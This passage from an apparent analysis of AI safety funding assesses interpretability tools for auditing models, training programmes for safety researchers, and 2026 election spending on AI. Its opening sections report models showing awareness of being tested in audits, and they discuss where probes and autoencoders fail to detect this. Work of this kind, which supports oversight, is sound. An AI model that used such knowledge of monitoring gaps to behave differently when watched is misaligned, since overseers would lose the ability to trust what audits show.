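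Anthropic has made a similar measurement of test awareness. Its verbaliser and the model's own text together showed signs of it in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in behavioural audits, and in most of these the model had not mentioned a test. In real programming work by Anthropic's staff, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs, which suggests that the verbaliser doesn't flag test awareness indiscriminately. However, a probe built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so a company's list of suspicious cases would depend on which tool it used.

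### Are the readings real?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The gap was largest on kinds of request that had not appeared in the training examples. The team cut back its research on autoencoders. A likely reason for the gap is that the autoencoder's sum only approximates the activations, and what it leaves out may include information the task requires.

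Probes are therefore the better choice when a company knows what it is looking for and has examples. Autoencoders are still better for finding problems that nobody has thought of. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, comparing features across training pointed staff towards test awareness without labelled examples of it. This is mixed evidence for the advantage of autoencoders, because the model had also begun to mention tests more often in plain text.

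DeepMind's team later proposed that researchers judge interpretability tools by how well they perform on practical stand-in tasks related to safety, and spend less effort on reverse-engineering whole models. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of that proposal, largely agrees and cites the Sonnet 4.5 result as support. But the review objects that the proposal never explains how researchers would notice that a stand-in task had stopped tracking the danger it represents. For example, a tool might become very good at finding lies researchers planted in a model but remain useless for finding lies a model learned by itself.

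A more basic worry is that the tools find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, autoencoders and other interpretability tools can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

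Interpretability readings can still be useful evidence if researchers run the same analysis on a random network, or with random features, and count only what goes beyond that baseline. Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 4.5 met this standard, since the random features produced no misbehaviour. An account of which features were active during a single episode, like those from Mythos Preview, is much weaker evidence unless a steering experiment supports it.

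### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders because they thought single neurons could not be interpreted. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit to study, citing one in a well-known image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron, so a second network, the autoencoder, is needed to separate them.

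In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. He examined the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He credits the improvement to better tools and newer models, and calls his conclusion a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job.

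Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that researchers can explain a model's output with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. After Cammarata's essay, his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, from which another AI model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage. This was an easy test, because the comparison passages were random text. They concede that some neurons do perform unrelated functions.

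*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what activates the neuron. One neuron responds to two inputs that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. The paper found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

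Large models may still be too big to read in full this way. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text as the smallest. Even if every neuron is readable, there might be far too many for people to read, which would leave the job to AI agents.

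For safety, the unexplained poles matter more than the average. In a model with a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000, which could include some involved in a rare and dangerous behaviour. A plan could also be spread over many neurons that each look harmless. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons were related to the fact.

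This would make audits cheaper, since nobody would have to train an autoencoder first. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple search detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's comparison showed much the same pattern.

### What outside money adds

The most detailed studies of the internals of frontier models come from the companies that own them, because only they have the weights. Outsiders work mainly on open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on the laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

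There is little data on grants for interpretability research, and Coefficient Giving's yearly totals don't list it separately. Itemised public grants labelled as interpretability total about $1 million, while the yearly number of preprints on the subject rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. $1 million could not have paid for that much research, so most of the money must have come from companies, universities, investors and grants filed under other headings.

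Companies spend so much in this field that displacement is a serious possibility, particularly for tools a developer would want for its own products. Some outside groups may also join developers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in Cammarata's work. An acquisition would give Goodfire's researchers better models to study, but they would then be examining their employer's products.

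Shared tools are a better candidate for grants, because many groups benefit and no single company has much reason to maintain them. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and neurons, has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free library for tracing how features produce an output, written by researchers at the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic. Since AI companies contributed to both projects, a funder should ask what the companies would have released without the grant.

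Outside money probably adds most when it funds sceptical work. A company that cites interpretability evidence in its case for releasing a model has little commercial reason to pay for research that undermines such evidence. Outsiders can do this research: Méloux and colleagues work mostly at a French university and the national research agency CNRS, and inneratom-ai needed only open models to check Goodfire's claims. DeepMind's report on autoencoders is an exception, because a company's own team published results against a method it had invested in.

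Contests to find secrets planted in models would also suit a philanthropic budget. They need no company's permission if they use open-weight models, and funders could use them to learn which tools help auditors most for a given amount of time and money. But an outsider would need the weights, the autoencoder and the test transcripts to check Anthropic's readings of its own models, and only Anthropic can provide those.

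## Training programmes and the supply of safety researchers and officials

Testing models, attacking safeguards and studying models' internals all require skilled people, and funders pay to train more of them. This training lowers risk only if a programme brings in someone who would otherwise have done something else, that person finds a useful post, and their work there changes a decision. Programmes often publish how many of their trainees enter the field, but it is much harder to find out how many would have entered anyway.

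### From a first course to a job

Many people start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact began teaching AI safety in 2022 and now also pays people to change careers. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted it $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in all, according to Manifund. In September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for people moving into the field. BlueDot's grants for career changers generally range from $20,000 to $200,000, and applicants wait 12 days on average for a decision.

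ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the technical skills for safety research to people who can already program. ARENA reports that 571 people applied for its five-week London course in summer 2026 and that 26 finished it. After an optional refresher, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and evaluations, and a final week on their own projects. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of £817,200 for the programme in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). If that money paid for three courses of this size, each place cost about £10,500.

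People who want to do research can then compete for a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises them on a real project. The largest is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. For its ten-week autumn 2026 round in Berkeley and London, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. About 2,200 people applied for the summer round and roughly 120 got an offer, according to MATS (2026). The fellowship has since expanded from two rounds a year to three.

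MATS depends heavily on one funder. Its *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Coefficient's money. AI companies have given MATS only small amounts of computing credit, such as $120,000 worth from OpenAI in 2026.

### Recruits for government

Governments need people who understand the technology well enough to test models, write rules and advise ministers. Some come through the same fellowships, such as MATS, which has tracks in policy and technical governance and encourages applications from people with a background in national security or biosecurity. Others come straight from universities and AI companies.

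In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count recruitment among AISI's successes, because the institute has drawn skilled technical staff into government while paying less than private employers. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against giving them too many tasks. AISI's record suggests that interesting work and early access to new models can partly make up for lower pay. But that attraction is fragile, because AISI can lose its early access, as it did for 17 days when the White House asked companies in September to withhold new models from it.

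A government's budget largely fixes how many specialists it can employ, so training more candidates mainly changes who gets the posts. That can still matter a great deal if a post would otherwise stay empty or go to an official who has to rely on what companies say. But a country with few posts gains little from having many applicants. CAISI's $10 million would pay for only 50 people at $200,000 each (an assumed figure for pay and overheads), even if it spent nothing on computing.

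Philanthropy can also draw people out of government. The leader of Resolution, for example, came from AISI, so his move added nobody to the field.

### What one more researcher costs

A funder can estimate the cost of each person a programme adds to the field:

cost per added worker = programme cost ÷ (participants × share who enter the field × share of entrants who would not have entered otherwise)

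Ryan Kidd, of the MATS fellowship, wrote in late 2025 that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and that 80 per cent of fellows who finished before 2025 work on AI safety. If none of that 80 per cent would have entered the field without the fellowship, each added worker costs $51,000 ($40,800 ÷ 0.8).

That price is for expanding a programme that already has offices and staff, so the average cost is probably higher. The 2025 donations to MATS come to about $104,000 for each of the 200 fellows it then supported per year, though some of that money may have paid for later rounds.

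| Share of entrants who would not have entered otherwise | Cost per added worker at $40,800 a fellow | At $104,000 a fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51,000 | $130,000 |
| 50% | $102,000 | $260,000 |
| 25% | $204,000 | $520,000 |
| 10% | $510,000 | $1.3 million |

The answer varies tenfold with a number that MATS has not measured.

AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme, puts beginners into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and career tracking to estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become safety researchers. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp quoted Arb's preliminary result of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the estimate depends on judgements about what each participant would have done without the camp.

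Even so, the comparison with MATS suggests that placement rate is a poor way to rank programmes. MATS chooses people who are already close to a research career, so most of them enter the field, but many might have done so anyway. The camp accepts people whose prospects are less certain. Few of them become researchers, but those who do may be more likely to be people who would not have done so without the programme.

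### People who would have come anyway

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four rounds, and 46 per cent replied. Of the 72 respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment or related safety research and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The combined share among all former participants could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

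In the same survey, 78 per cent said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without the fellowship, and wasn't sure that this was a change for the better. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend.

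A later survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. In its analysis, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper limit on the fellowship's effect.

Even a survey that everyone answered would suffer from selection bias, because programmes pick the applicants most likely to succeed, and those people would often have succeeded elsewhere. For example, when ARENA's latest course ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, a placement rate of 23 per cent, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of them had those opportunities as a direct result of the course. The course had therefore led to no confirmed jobs by its last day, though some of its effect would come later.

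If 80 per cent of fellows enter the field, and 60 per cent of equally strong applicants who don't get a place also enter it, the fellowship adds only 20 people per hundred places, a quarter of the 80 fellows who enter. At the lower price in the table, each additional person costs $204,000.

Many rejected applicants apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26 per cent, had applied before. This figure doesn't show what share of all rejected applicants stay in the field, because it leaves out those who gave up and those who found a safety job by another route and had little reason to reapply.

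The formula also omits any benefit from helping people enter the field sooner. ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, nearly five weeks longer than the course. For 26 people, that saves roughly 120 weeks of study. At £10,500 a place, each week saved costs about £2,300. This estimate relies on participants' guesses about their own learning, and one said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

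### A comparison that programmes could make

None of these surveys followed a comparison group of similar people who did not get a place. MATS could build one fairly cheaply from its own applicants. In the rounds it has analysed, data on applicants explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. A timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well the fellows did. If selection is that noisy, the people who just missed a place were probably much like those who just got one.

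MATS made about 120 offers in its summer 2026 round and had a waiting list of 63. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety two years later, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. MATS could then be fairly confident that the fellowship had some effect, but it would need several rounds to detect a gap of five points. A lottery for the last few dozen places would be a fairer test, because mentors may notice promise that doesn't show in the application data.

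People on the waiting list may join a later round or another fellowship. The comparison would then measure the value of a place at MATS now relative to other training, rather than no training. That estimate would be useful to a funder choosing between programmes, but it would understate what training as a whole achieves.

### Research years as a unit

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models that measure a training programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). This is meant to improve on a count of new workers, which would give a gifted scientist and a struggling student equal weight. One QARY is a year's work, done now and at peak productivity, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The models give more weight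 to more able people and more relevant topics, and less to work done later.

Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simple case. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Their careers would run from 2 to 60 years from now, so each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, research years. If they would otherwise work on topics of no value to safety, as the paper assumes, the programme adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

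The full models add further weights and give these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
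| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

One scientist's year counts as 84 because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant. The bottom row implies that a $5,200 social event did more than three times as much for safety research as a $9 million fellowship, which is hard to believe. The models' builders call their inputs "first-pass guesses", drawn from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of the center's staff. They didn't discuss the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers.

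The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. With the default discount of 20 per cent a year, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. The discount, together with adjustments for productivity and for people who leave AI research, cuts the value of undergraduate stipends from 18,000 research years per million dollars to 340. Someone who expects later research to be more valuable, because it can study more advanced AI systems, would reach very different conclusions.

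The center chose this discount because an early researcher can shape a field while it is small. By the same reasoning, an extra researcher should add less in 2026 than in 2023, since the field has grown. The models give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a funder can't use them to choose between training a scientist and training an official.

### Mentors, posts and useful problems

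MATS places about 120 fellows with around 100 mentors in each round. In its 2024 survey, 72 per cent of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a large part of its value, and the least helpful mentors generally had little time or experience. Running three rounds a year increases the programme's need for good mentors.

If each mentor gives five hours a week for ten weeks, mentoring takes 5,000 hours in total, or 2.5 years of an experienced researcher's work. The fellows work a combined 24 years, but the Center for AI Safety's models weight a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. By that measure the fellows' work is worth 2.4 years, about as much as their mentors gave up, so the fellowship adds to research overall only through what fellows do afterwards.

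Trainees then need jobs, and their pay soon exceeds the cost of their training. At an assumed $200,000 a year for salary and overheads, employing one person for ten years costs $2 million. There were signs of a job shortage in 2024, when 39% of MATS's respondents wanted job recommendations and one had been applying for safety posts for years. Philanthropic budgets have risen steeply since, and Coefficient Giving now says that good projects outnumber the people to run them. A trainee who gets a job may still displace someone nearly as good, especially if the fellowship mainly improved the trainee's CV.

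People who start organisations create jobs for others. Kidd says that a tenth of the fellows from before 2025 founded a safety organisation or team. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, whose chief executive says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Another is Timaeus, which began with $143,000 from Manifund's donors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. If a few founders account for most of a programme's value, the average cost per worker is a poor measure of that value. But MATS, Manifund and Coefficient Giving can each claim credit for the same success, so adding up their claims would count it three times.

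More people also can't solve every problem that holds back safety work, such as outside researchers' dependence on companies for access.

AI is taking over some of the work these programmes train people to do, from finding jailbreaks to sorting suspicious samples of a model's behaviour. This shortens the period in which a new researcher's skills are scarce. A worker who cost $204,000 to add and stays useful for ten years supplies about 4.5 years of research at the center's 20 per cent discount, or $46,000 per year of research. If AI can do the same work after three years, the worker supplies only 2.4 years, at about $84,000 each, and a student who won't graduate until then supplies none.

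However, AI could make some people more valuable for a while. A researcher who can direct a dozen AI agents and recognise a flawed result will get more done than one who runs every experiment by hand. Programmes that teach judgement about which problems matter should therefore stay useful longer than those that teach coding, though judgement takes more than five or ten weeks to learn.

### Should safety researchers work at frontier companies?

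Some trainees join the companies that build frontier models. ARENA selects people who seem likely to choose safety over general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both. In MATS's 2024 survey, only 1.4 per cent of respondents said they were working on making AI more capable, but those on companies' safety teams generally classed their work as alignment. People now disagree about whether those jobs count as successes for the programme.

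In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, appeals directly to such staff. He argues that companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a particular company or country must build advanced AI first because others would be less responsible, since he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He wants people to join independent groups such as LawZero, his own nonprofit, which seeks to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he was also recruiting for his own organisation.

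He concedes that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Much of the evidence on safeguards and interpretability supports this case for staying. Company staff fixed the faults that AISI found, and only they could monitor Claude Mythos Preview's activations during training. Safety work can also speed up AI development through capability spillover, but a successor in the same job would have that effect too.

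Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The strength of this worry depends on how good the replacement would be. Suppose a company would replace a departing safety researcher with someone 80 per cent as effective, while a nonprofit would otherwise leave its post empty. The company would lose a fifth of the researcher's output and the nonprofit would gain a full researcher's output, so leaving would do more good unless work inside the company was more than five times as valuable as work at the nonprofit. If many people left at once, the replacements would be worse. If they were only 50 per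 cent as effective, staying would be better if work inside the company was more than twice as valuable. Bengio's advice is therefore easier to defend for one person than for a whole team, unless a mass departure would also slow the company down, as he wants.

Access has little value if staff don't use it to change decisions. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who try to make their own work safe and accept the race as given. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior colleagues who stayed publicly backed Coxon's warning of a possible catastrophe.

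Benton's own choice reduces the conflict between access and independence. He thinks the public won't support restraint as long as it can't see what happens inside the companies, and he hopes METR can prove that outside checks are possible. A month after he wrote this, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. Jobs like these let a researcher see a company's evidence without working for it, but there are very few, and the company decides how many.

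## Awareness-raising and election spending: from public concern to political pressure

Campaigners and donors also try to win public support for restraint on AI directly, through open letters, books, videos, news coverage and election campaigns. For this to lower catastrophic risk, a message has to reach people, change what they believe, and make them care enough to vote or protest. That pressure then has to change what a politician or company does.

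Most Americans support AI safety, but few treat it as their top voting issue. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, 80 per cent supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The economy came first, with 22 per cent. Campaigns therefore have much more room to make supporters care about the issue than to win new supporters.

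Half a per cent of voters can still decide a close race. In a district where 300,000 people vote, that is 1,500 people, and if all of them switched sides, the margin would move by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, argues that politics depends on assembling such small groups of voters who feel strongly about an issue. His argument applies only to people who would otherwise have voted the other way or stayed at home.

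### Do messages change minds?

Open letters are the cheapest way to spread a warning. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers showed the statement to members of the public and sorted the comments of those who disagreed into themes. They warn that the comments may be about this particular statement and not AI risk in general. The statement ranks AI alongside other threats to whole societies, so someone could think AI is dangerous and still reject the comparison.

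Randomised experiments are better evidence of a message's effects. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They did not make people less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

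Other tests are smaller or weaker in design. The pilot in *Effective AI Outreach* found that short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulating it, but it had only 100 participants. At that size, a percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and more if the researcher splits the sample to compare messages. The pilot's author also wants to build a mass movement, and so had a stake in the result. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a news item about AI and extinction. People who answer the same question twice within minutes can often guess whether the researcher hopes their rating will rise or fall.

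Books reach fewer people than headlines but hold their attention for hours. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025, but sales figures don't measure how many readers changed their minds and how many already agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard science book talk on 11 March 2026. Attendees were asked before and after the event how large they thought the risk was and how much priority it deserved. The results are also hard to interpret, because people who attend such a talk are unusual and there was no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home.

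A survey taken the same evening also can't show whether a change lasts. Better evidence comes from ordinary politics. In 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues got Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to let them randomize where and when about $2 million of advertising would start. The television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded within about a week. If the effects of messages about AI fade as quickly, a campaign in June does little to influence a vote in November unless something keeps the subject in the news.

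Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about catastrophe at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. They argue that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise concern more, and cite a test of messages on 1,063 people as support. Several of them work for advocacy groups or a campaign agency, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in promoting their approach.

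Following their advice has a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe. Voters who are angry about jobs may demand retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop someone from using a model to make a pathogen. A politician who wins on the jobs message may still be more willing to regulate AI companies in general, but whether that happens depends on who writes the bill after the election.

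### The price of a minute of attention

Video is the one form of awareness-raising for which anyone has published a detailed cost comparison. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, took their model from GiveWell, which ranks health charities by what they achieve per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

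Qa rates the audience. A random person counts as 1, and an audience of only the American president might count as a billion. Qf rates how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known explainer of AI safety. Qm rates the message, from 1 for the one a funder most wants people to hear to −1 for its exact opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels deliver 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, at $8 million for 120 million viewers, also buys about 8, or 24 if each viewer counts three times because the audience is mainly American.

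But much of the videos' apparent advantage comes from the ratings. Miles's videos cost an estimated $1 million over ten years, and people watched about 31.6 million minutes of them, or 32 minutes per dollar. That is four times as many as advertising gets. Abramovitch and Chen rated his audience at 12, which raises the figure to about 380 before any adjustment for the message. The figure would have been about 126 if they had rated his audience at 4, as they did for the animation channel Rational Animations. They gave Miles the high rating because nearly all of the roughly 50 people they asked named him first, but other people might have given different answers.

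The raw data were also unreliable. One creator complained that the ranking understated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. By his figures, his score was 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but kept his cost estimate of 13 weeks at $2,000 a week, because he counts unpaid work. The creator had counted four weeks. With the creator's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the score is about 120, more than six times the original. The ranking also assumed that people watch a third of a long podcast. The creator thought the share was far lower, and his own most popular podcasts averaged 12 per cent.

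A funder could learn little about risk even from perfect data on viewing. Ten minutes of watch time count the same whether the viewer already agreed or was persuaded by the video, and YouTube doesn't record what viewers understood or did next. A funder could learn more from a follow-up survey, or by asking applicants to training programmes what first interested them in AI safety.

Abramovitch found some evidence of this kind by chance. Three people told him that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If the videos brought in no one else, each worker cost about $333,000, which is within the range of plausible costs for a worker added by the MATS fellowship. There are probably others, since he spoke to so few people. But those three may be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, just as fellowship alumni may be.

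### Paying for journalism

A news story can change a decision by reaching the few people who can act on it, even if it doesn't persuade the general public. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend $10 million on mainstream and independent coverage of AI by the end of 2027, partly through grants to newsrooms, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026).

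Reporting may have helped to stop a large political donation in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest campaign network, after a backlash among OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin (2026) say in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that articles in their own newsletter, Transformer, reportedly helped to cause the backlash. They have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI's staff had other reasons to object. If the articles did contribute, they helped to stop a donation nearly as large as Leading the Future's total spending on candidates by then.

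Grants for journalism carry two risks. AI was among the biggest stories of 2026, so a grant may pay for coverage that a newsroom had already planned. Readers may also discount a warning about AI if people who campaign on AI risk paid for the article. Newsrooms can reduce this second risk by disclosing the grant and giving the funder no say over what they publish.

### Election money in 2026

The largest test of political spending on AI so far was the US midterm election of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Most of the money went through super PACs, political action committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

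Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, with strong backing from Anthropic. Carson told NOTUS that Public First's side had $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment, while the other side had $100 million and 15 per cent.

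By 6 November, pro-safety groups had overtaken industry groups in spending, with $44.4 million against $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The pro-safety figure includes populist groups hostile to AI companies. Another tracker puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

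The sums groups announce are a poor guide to what they spend. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They spent about $28 million on candidates and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Unpaid pledges, or spending on things other than federal candidates, could account for the remaining $90 million or so.

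Some of the pro-safety money also comes from the AI industry. Gage counts $40 million from Anthropic to Public First's nonprofit arm, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has forbidden spending its gifts on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), the technology critic Molly White says the contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Rules that suit a safety-minded company can also help its business, so voters and legislators have some reason to discount both sides' arguments.

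### When the money meets opposing money

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's main law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

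Opposing spending can cancel much of a donation's effect. Suppose that each $1 million of advantage over the other side adds 0.2 percentage points to a candidate's vote share (an invented figure). Public First's $15 million would have gained Bores 3 points if unopposed, but only 1.4 against $8.1 million in opposing spending. If each side had then spent another $10 million, his vote share would not have changed.

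The money may have mattered more to politicians in other districts. Industry groups spend heavily against one candidate partly to frighten others, and a legislator who expects help from the other side has less to fear. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that members of Congress will fear the industry's groups less after November. That would be a benefit of Public First's spending even though its candidate lost. This is hard to verify because legislators seldom admit to dropping a bill out of fear. A state legislator could equally conclude from Bores's defeat that writing an AI law invites an $8 million campaign against its author.

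This spending also does little to raise public concern, since much of the advertising never mentions AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from a branch of Leading the Future that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was about investing in technology to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in Illinois ran advertisements about opposing President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries. Such advertising is meant to change who holds office without changing what voters believe about AI. But it may have changed their beliefs by accident. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concludes that the industry's own spending made AI a more visible issue.

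### Why a winning record proves little

A campaign group can win nearly every race it enters without influencing any of them, if it backs candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed success in 86 of the 93 races in which it spent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

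AI groups avoided close races too. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, Sledge calculated. Where races were close, the swing to the Democrats explains most of the results without any help from AI money:

| Candidates and money from AI groups | Result | Another explanation |
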